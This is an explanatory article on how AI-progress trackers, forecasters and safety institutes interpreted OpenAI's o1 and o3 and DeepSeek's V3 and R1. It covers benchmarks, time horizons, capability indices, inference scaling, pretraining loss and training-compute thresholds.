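# How AI progress monitors handled the reasoning-model and DeepSeek surprises of 2024 and 2025

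## Who was tracking AI progress in 2024, and what each could measure

Monitoring AI progress means tracking what AI systems can do, how much computing goes into them, and how fast both change. Developers publish test scores for their own models, but those scores also serve as advertising, so governments, investors and safety researchers want figures from someone else. By 2024, a small field supplied these figures and focused mainly on large language models. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next.

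Four announcements between September 2024 and January 2025 surprised many people in the field. Three of them concerned reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

- 12 September 2024: OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave results the same day for both the preview and the full o1, which was still unreleased.
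- 20 December 2024: OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, with test scores but no public release. The company did not explain how o3 worked, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) noted. Selected outside safety testers would get it first, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini*.
- 26 December 2024: the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model of the ordinary, non-reasoning kind, and let anyone download it.
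- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and also free to download. DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance on par with o1.

### Benchmarks and the two kinds of compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models' scores can be compared. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

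A benchmark no longer separates the leading models once they all score near the top, and researchers then call it saturated. OpenAI wrote in its o1 announcement that two popular mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, had reached this point, and it used the AIME instead, a competition for strong American high-school students. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, says a benchmark usually lasts one to three years. A test so hard that every model scores zero also fails to show real differences between them until some model starts to get answers right.

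Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, times the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek (2024). Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate covers the final training run, which produced the released model, but not experiments or failed attempts.

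Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer. Using more of it to get better answers is called inference scaling. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the same model's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. A reasoning model's score is therefore hard to interpret unless the amount of inference compute is reported with it.

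### Four kinds of monitor

Benchmark trackers and leaderboards test models or collect published scores, then present the results in tables and charts. Some leaderboards ask people to vote between two anonymous answers and use the votes to rate models, much as chess federations rate players. Epoch AI (2024) opened its Benchmarking Hub on 27 November 2024, eleven weeks after o1-preview and less than a month before o3. It began with two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and the hardest level of MATH.

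Independent runs are useful because their results can differ from what developers report. When Anthropic released a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond; Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%. Epoch attributes such gaps to differences in settings, which developers often don't state. But running the tests requires access to the model, so a tracker that reports only its own results has no score for a model that has only been announced.

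Compute analysts use parameter counts, data sizes and hardware details to estimate each model's training compute, then look for trends across models. Epoch AI also does this, and its *2024 Impact Report* reports more than 170 new training-compute estimates that year. The report calls the growth of compute in pretraining, the initial stage of learning from text, the most important driver of AI advances over the previous decade. If that relation holds, training compute is a fair proxy for capability. The relation is weaker for reasoning models, because some of their gains come from reinforcement learning after pretraining and some from inference. A database of training runs captures the gains from inference poorly or not at all.

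Forecasters publish dates and probabilities. Some survey AI researchers about when they expect a given milestone. Platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions from volunteers and update the combined forecast as people revise their views. Other researchers extrapolate from past benchmark scores. Forecasts are useful because they are recorded in advance, so anyone can check whether they were right. But they share the flaws of the benchmarks or milestones they refer to.

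The United States and the United Kingdom had only recently set up AI Safety Institutes to test advanced models. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and later published its own scores. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, issued alongside the o3 announcement, names both institutes among its testing partners, so an institute may see a model before the public does. Expert reports, such as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, give policymakers a consensus reading of published research. These reports take time to draft and review, so a model that appears late in the process may get only a paragraph or be left out.

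These monitors were not fully independent of one another. Epoch tracked benchmarks, analyzed compute, contributed to the International Scientific Report, and advised a British government department. OpenAI sponsored Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark and then featured it in the o3 announcement. Because of these ties, agreement between two monitors may amount to one piece of evidence, though the ties don't make the figures wrong.

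### Two ways to put models on one scale

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a trend over several years. The two measures analysts now use most to track such trends are the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both date from 2025, so nobody could consult them when o1 and o3 appeared.

In March 2025, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an AI model has an estimated 50% chance of success. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds, converting data files by working out the rules from examples takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial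 testing tool with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours. METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to estimate how its chance of success varied with the human time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3 had one of 110 minutes.

People often misread the number, which describes the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the model works. The model usually needs less time than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

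The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes, which falls within that range, so part of the growth that followed may look more impressive than it was.

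A capability index takes another route and combines many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then ties them together with one equation:

score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function, sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty the bracket is zero, and sigmoid(0) is exactly 50%. Take an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.2:

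| Model's capability | Slope × (capability − difficulty) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | −4 | 2% |
| 140 | 0 | 50% |
| 150 | 2 | 88% |
| 160 | 4 | 98% |
| 170 | 6 | 99.8% |

Raising capability from 140 to 150 adds 38 percentage points to the benchmark score. The next ten points of capability add about 10 percentage points, and the ten after that add less than 2. Someone watching only this benchmark would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, even though capability rose by the same amount each time. The index therefore needs harder benchmarks to replace easier ones as they saturate.

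A benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML (slope 0.08), but only about 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, by having a computer search for the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This works because the benchmarks have models in common. If models A and B share one benchmark and B and C share another, the fit can compare A with C. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

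One number cannot describe a model fully. Ho and colleagues show that several Claude models do better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A deeper dispute concerns the units. Epoch AI's *FAQ* treats the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the spacing comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. This hardly affects how models rank, but it matters a good deal for claims about speed, because a steeper line shows faster progress only if the units are the same size throughout the scale.

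### What counts as reading an event correctly

A monitor assessing a new release may want to know how capable the model is, whether the rate of progress has changed, or why it changed, and each question needs different evidence. Anyone with access to the model and a decent set of tests can get a rough estimate of its capability within weeks. Detecting a change in the rate of progress is harder because it requires results on a single scale for a series of models from before and after the change. Epoch AI (2026) used data of this sort to identify a potential acceleration near April 2024. Explaining a change requires facts about compute, data and training methods, which developers disclose unevenly. For example, an analyst could correctly accept R1's scores and still be badly mistaken about what the model cost to build.

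Three dates matter for each of the four events: when a monitor first recorded it, when someone first interpreted it correctly, and when official bodies caught up. The correction lag is the time between an event or claim and the first published interpretation that later evidence supports. It can be measured only in hindsight, and it doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a careful analysis.

Just recording a new model's result could take months. According to the update log on METR's time-horizon page, which went live in February 2026 but lists earlier additions, METR added R1 on 6 March 2025, 45 days after its release, and V3 on 27 June, 183 days after its release. Part of the delay was unavoidable, since one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, but METR also has limited capacity and does not try to cover every model. METR added o3 on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released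 it to the public and 117 days after OpenAI announced it in December. The announcement is the fairer starting point because forecasters and journalists were already reacting to OpenAI's scores in December.

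## What had been predicted before the first reasoning model

By the time OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, forecasters had put probabilities on future benchmark scores, researchers had measured how much extra inference compute could improve performance, and reporters had written about a secret reasoning project at OpenAI. The forecasters mostly underestimated progress. Some of the researchers and reporters came closer, but a prediction can be right about the direction of a change and wrong about its date or size, so direction, date and size need to be judged separately.

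### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, and 80 subject experts. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, and the institute graded the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probabilities the two groups had given to what AI systems in fact achieved:

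| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

About one in eleven events given a 9% chance should happen, so one such event doesn't prove the forecaster wrong. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of error. If the four questions had been independent, the chance of all four results would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they weren't independent. A few years of fast AI progress would raise the odds of all four, so the misses look more like one big mistake about AI than four separate ones.

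The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general. In the same tournament, their median forecasts for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram, but the actual price was $7.50. They were also far too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

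The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole tournament. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the rules suited many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

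These results are weaker evidence about reasoning models than the table suggests, because AI had made much of its progress on MATH before o1 existed. GPT-4 initially scored 42.5%, and by May 2024 other researchers had used better methods to raise that to 84.3%, close to the scores of expert human testers. Only the olympiad result clearly came after reasoning models arrived, and both groups had given it the lowest odds.

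### What the experts would commit to in May 2024

Four months before o1 was released, 75 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations had nominated members of its advisory panel, so the report was about as close to an official scientific view as existed at the time.

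The group was clear that capabilities had risen rapidly by many measures and had often beaten experts' expectations. It reported that different experts thought progress could continue "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", and that some considered a slowdown by far the most likely outcome. This was an honest account of the disagreement, but it ruled out almost nothing as a forecast.

Researchers disagreed about how to interpret the progress already made. Some believed that larger models had become better at understanding and reasoning, so much more compute, plus perhaps some moderate new ideas, could bring them to human level on most cognitive tasks. Others believed that the current approach lacked essential ingredients such as causal reasoning and common sense. They thought AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare, unpredictable and possibly many years away. Reasoning models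 did not fit either view neatly, because they required more than larger pretraining runs but still used the existing kind of language model and arrived within months.

The group gave numbers only for training. It said that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and that, if trends held, some models by the end of 2026 would be trained with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest 2023 models, using methods 3 to 20 times more efficient. It discussed inference mainly in terms of the compute needed to serve a growing number of users.

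The document nevertheless contained much of what a reader would have needed to anticipate o1. Bengio's group noted that many researchers were trying to give models "system 2" reasoning, the slow and deliberate kind, and described methods for structuring a model's reasoning and for choosing the best of several answers. But the group did not list inference compute as a driver of progress alongside training compute, data and better techniques, so anyone who used that list to decide what to watch would not have been watching inference compute when o1 came out in September.

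### Evidence that longer thinking would pay

The idea had a solid precedent in games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The models used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before choosing one. On the largest board, nine cells by nine, Jones varied the search from 1 position to 512 without changing the trained model, and found that bigger searches made it play substantially better.

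Jones could then calculate that a model with a tenth of the training compute could play equally well by searching about 15 times as much. Jones had expected extra search to need much less compute than extra training for the same improvement, and was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. Jones's explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up.

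Hex has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so the same rate might not hold for language. In 2023, Epoch AI's Villalobos and Atkinson looked at a wider set of techniques. Their rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, was that each technique could cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

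The best case was repeated sampling, where the model attempts a problem many times and a checker picks out a correct attempt. If checking takes few resources, a million times more inference could replace up to a thousand times more training. If it takes many, about 28 times more inference could replace at most ten times more training. Villalobos and Atkinson had no figures for chain of thought, the written-out steps that reasoning models rely on, and marked the effect of scale as unknown. They also noted that existing systems used very little of the inference compute these methods could use.

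Epoch AI concluded from the rule that a lab free to adjust both training and inference compute should use similar amounts for each. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. By using ten times as much for training, it could cut inference compute tenfold and deliver the same quality for 20 units instead of 101. Epoch AI acknowledged that someone might discover new ways to trade one for the other, which would extend the range over which the trade worked. Training a model to make good use of a long chain of thought would be one such way.

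The most explicit published prediction came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, whose book-length *Situational Awareness* appeared on 4 June 2024. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner argued that models had a "test-time compute overhang". GPT-4 could think coherently for only hundreds of tokens, the equivalent of a person spending a few minutes on a problem. Millions of tokens would be equivalent to months. Aschenbrenner guessed that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might teach a model to catch its own errors, make plans and search for solutions. OpenAI later described its training of o1 in similar terms.

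Public predictions had therefore got both the direction and the mechanism right, but they deserve only qualified credit. Aschenbrenner's background makes it hard to tell how much he inferred from public evidence and how much came from a sense of what OpenAI was working on. His essay also listed several improvements besides longer thinking, including better use of computers, longer memory and synthetic training data, and it is easy in 2026 to single out the one that succeeded.

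### How large a gain to expect

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. *From GPT-4 to AGI* used Jones's rate from the board game Hex to estimate that four more orders of magnitude of inference compute might be worth about three of pretraining compute, very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The estimate explicitly assumed that language would behave like Hex and that models could use that much inference compute at all. On 2 August 2024, Kannegieter objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's wider case for human-level AI by 2027 depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

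Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* gave more modest figures. It found that some improvements made after training matched the effect of 5 to 20 times more training compute, at under 1% of the cost. In August 2024, a month before o1, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* directly tested two ways of spending extra inference compute on language models. One searched among possible solutions using a second model that scored each step, and the other let the model adapt its answers to the prompt. With total compute held equal, the extra inference could make a small model outperform one 14 times larger.

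That result held only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. How well each method worked also depended heavily on the difficulty of the prompt, so the researchers improved efficiency more than fourfold by varying the approach for each prompt. Extra attempts help a model find answers it is already capable of producing, but an experiment of this kind couldn't show whether reinforcement learning could make it capable of solving harder problems.

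Later data suggest that early estimates of the trade-off between training and inference compute were quite good. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared the inference needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond at different levels of training compute. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million compared with 111,300), close to the factor of 15 that Jones found in Hex. The match may be partly luck, since it comes from one score on one benchmark. It also covers only a tenfold difference in training compute, while Aschenbrenner had imagined a thousandfold difference. MIRI also stresses that the trade-off has limits.

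Researchers had therefore foreseen the size of the gain only partly. They had a decent idea of how much thinking it took to replace a given amount of training, but little idea of how far language models could continue that trade. None of these estimates gave an expected score on GPQA Diamond or the AIME for a model released in 2024, so benchmark trackers could not use them to compare OpenAI's announced results with a forecast.

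### When it would arrive

Aschenbrenner expected models that worked like remote colleagues by 2027 but did not predict when the first model that thought at length would appear. Only the press came close to predicting a release date, and it relied on leaks.

The first leak came in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), Reuters reported on a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star". An anonymous source said that, "given vast computing resources", the new model could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students. Reuters couldn't verify this. Even if true, the claim was hardly alarming, because GPT-4 could already answer a good share of the much harder MATH questions. The remark about computing resources now looks most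 interesting, although the source didn't specify whether they were used for training or answering. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, repeated the claims about mathematics and a possible threat to humanity but left that remark out.

Much better information arrived the following summer. Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024), published on 13 July, identified Strawberry as the new name for Q*. One source described a special form of post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, and compared it to STaR, a 2022 Stanford method in which a model repeatedly creates its own training data. Two people had seen demonstrations in which the system answered science and mathematics questions that no commercial model could answer. Four others had heard OpenAI say in private pitches that it was close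 to releasing technology with much stronger reasoning, though Reuters could not establish how close.

Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) covered the same news two days later, along with a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's leaders had told staff they were "on the cusp" of "reasoners", the second of the company's five levels of progress towards general AI. Axios was sceptical. It pointed out that eight months after the Q* rumours OpenAI's latest product was GPT-4o, a multimodal version of ChatGPT, and suggested that the new labels might be hand-waving. This doubt was reasonable because there were no scores and no product to test, but it looked mistaken within two months.

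In late August, The Information reported that OpenAI's researchers aimed to launch Strawberry "as soon as this fall" and that it could solve mathematics problems it hadn't seen before. PYMNTS dates the news of a fall release to 27 August. Extracts posted on the forum LessWrong as *OpenAI shows Strawberry to feds* added that answers would probably be more accurate but might be slower. On 10 September, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s most advanced AI model Strawberry to launch earlier than planned* (2024) relayed another report from The Information, which said that the model would launch within two weeks and would take 10 to 20 seconds to process a question.

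OpenAI released o1 two days later, and *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024) confirmed that it was Strawberry. Monitors would have had two months' warning that a reasoning model was near if they trusted the July reporting, but only two days if they waited for a firm launch window. In either case, they would not have known what to expect from the model. The last leak before the launch included complaints from early testers that the answers might not be good enough to justify the wait.

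## How OpenAI's o1 registered in autumn 2024

The leaks had not revealed how good the model would be. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI published two graphs and a table of scores. Both graphs plotted o1's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME against compute. One showed accuracy rising as OpenAI put more compute into reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising as the finished model spent longer thinking. The compute axes were logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount.

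OpenAI gave no FLOP figures for o1's reinforcement learning or thinking time. It wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining and that it was still investigating them. Analysts who estimated training compute now knew that both mattered too, but they had no published figures to use.

The table compared GPT-4o, an ordinary model, with o1-preview and the full o1. The public could use only o1-preview, so outsiders could not check the best results. These are the main single-attempt scores, along with ratings from simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site:

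| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, all subjects | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

On a 15-question AIME paper, o1 got about 11 answers right, while GPT-4o got one or two. OpenAI also had people with PhDs answer the GPQA Diamond questions, and o1 became the first model to beat them. The company cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects.

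The size of the jump depended heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, o1 gained 33 points over GPT-4o in physics but only 8 in biology. MMLU scores hardly changed, and o1-preview did slightly better than the full o1, so someone who followed only that test would have seen a routine upgrade. On MATH, o1-preview scored only about a point more than other researchers had already achieved with GPT-4 by May 2024, though they had needed special methods.

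o1's results also depended on how many attempts it was allowed. OpenAI gave a version of the model extra training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. It could submit 50 programs per problem, which OpenAI chose from a larger pool using a selection procedure. Choosing them at random would have earned about 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

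OpenAI also asked human trainers to choose between anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some language tasks. A leaderboard based on users' votes would therefore probably show a smaller jump if many of its users wanted help with writing.

### Tests that barely moved

Outside testers soon tried o1-preview on their own benchmarks. One was ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. After hundreds of people asked how o1 would do, ARC Prize tested it with the same software it had used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. The scores were modest, and ARC Prize publicly wondered why they differed so much from the results on the AIME and the programming olympiad.

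Results differed even among mathematics benchmarks. FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) lists the first results as 1% for o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o, and 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The one-point gap means little, because each model had only one trial and the benchmark was too hard to separate them. o1-preview may have been better than its score, because it solved a handful of problems more reliably than the other models when testers ran it five times.

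RE-Bench is harder to explain away. METR built it from seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a program run faster or reducing a model's errors. A score of 1.0 matches an engineer's reference solution, and higher scores are possible. Binksmith and colleagues give these results for the end of 2024:

| Who did the work | Score | Attempts | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 0.61 | Best of 128, 30 minutes each | $1,300 |
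| o1-preview | 0.60 | Best of 16, 2 hours each | $600 |
| Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.39 | Best of 128, 30 minutes each | $1,500 |
| Median human expert | 0.66 | One, 8 hours | $1,500 |
| Human experts, best of eight | 1.27 | Eight, 8 hours each | $10,000 |

Claude and o1-preview reached nearly the same score with different set-ups. Claude used "modular", a very simple scaffold (the software around a model that lets it act) in which it could repeatedly run code and see the results. It made 128 separate attempts at each problem, and an automatic scoring function picked the best one. o1-preview made 16 attempts in AIDE, a scaffold that drafts solutions and builds on the better ones. In total, Claude had 64 hours for each problem and o1-preview had 32, and o1-preview's attempts cost less than half as much.

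Taking the best of 128 attempts is also inference scaling, so the comparison was between one model that reasoned at length and another that made many attempts. They performed equally well on these seven problems. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the models, scaffolds and time limits all differed.

The comparison between the original and new Claude 3.5 Sonnet is cleaner, because both had the same scaffold, time limit and number of attempts. The new version, an update to an ordinary model, scored 0.61, up from 0.39. Someone looking only at RE-Bench could reasonably have picked Anthropic's October release as the main event of the autumn.

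One plausible reason for the disagreement is that computers can quickly check answers to competition problems, which makes such problems ideal for reinforcement learning. RE-Bench requires hours of experiments, where being quick at hard puzzles may help less. Later reasoning models did pull ahead. Binksmith and colleagues report that METR found o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, beat the median human across five of the tasks when it had 32 hours in total.

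METR had also tested the o1 models before their release and concluded that it could not confidently put an upper limit on their capabilities in the time it had access. The forum post *OpenAI o1* quotes this conclusion from the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the models. Low scores in the first weeks were therefore weak evidence of low ability, because better scaffolding or more attempts might have raised them. People tracking the scores also missed some of the good ones. Binksmith and colleagues listed 35% as the best result on a hacking benchmark, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1.

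Epoch AI later put o1 at about 143 on its capability index, which pools test results, and found faster growth from September 2024 onwards. This supported those who had taken the mathematics scores seriously.

### The scaling wall

In November 2024, two months after o1-preview came out, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters then quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. It became common to discuss whether AI scaling was "hitting a wall", and Binksmith and colleagues cite this discussion as background to the forecasting survey they opened on 30 November.

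These reports were compatible with o1's gains, which came from reinforcement learning and longer thinking rather than larger pretraining runs. Reuters presented o1's approach as a way around the shrinking gains from pretraining. The mistake was to infer from those shrinking gains that AI progress was slowing, which followed only if pretraining was the sole source of progress.

Outsiders could not check the claim about pretraining at the time because labs rarely published the relevant measurements. Two years later, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. This number describes how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate".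 Show the model the first three words, look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do this for every token in a test text and average the results:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)

On test text from OpenAI's own code, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 (lower is better). Since e^(−0.904) is about 0.405, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%.

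Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also compared OpenAI's losses with scores on an internal Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's post:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
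|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o with practically the same pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes the same comparison between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, the larger model that Orion became, predicted text better and scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. A larger pretraining run still brought a gain, but reasoning brought a bigger one. The exact difference is uncertain, since GPT-4.5 may also have had better training after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the index scores came from different test configurations too.

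Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, according to 机器之心, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index. The October update, which had raised the RE-Bench score so much, therefore left pretraining loss unchanged and added only about three points of general capability.

The published losses partly support the reports that pretraining had hit a wall, since pretraining improved slowly until early 2026 and then sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

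In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning. Raschka prefers to say that pretraining never plateaued but was boring, while reinforcement learning got most of the attention. The two readings differ mainly in emphasis, and a slow decline in loss is consistent with both.

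The data have weaknesses. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz warns that the losses may not be adjusted for this. The test text was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is safer because both models came after the change in tokens.

### What a training-compute threshold could miss

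Governments had meanwhile written training compute into their rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of US export rules, also used the 10^26 threshold (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

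A model like o1 can stay below such a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and then adds a tenth as much for reinforcement learning. The total of 5.5 × 10^25 is still well below the American threshold. A database of training runs would show barely more compute than for the previous model, even if the new one were far better at mathematics. The matching losses of GPT-4o and o1 suggest that o1 was developed in a similar way, though they don't prove that the two shared a pretrained model.

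The American and European training-compute thresholds, which are a factor of ten apart, don't count inference compute. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score without further training by choosing among 1,000 attempts. By MIRI's figures, using about 14 times as many tokens at inference could make up for a tenfold gap in training compute. Training DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, took about a third of the compute specified by the European threshold.

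Defenders of thresholds already had an answer before o1. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute as a first filter for models that may be risky. Crossing a threshold would lead to notification, tests and risk assessments, whose results would help determine the appropriate precautions. The paper also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and add other measures. Epoch AI likewise calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. Compute is also practical to use because developers can estimate it before starting a run, when there is no model to test yet.

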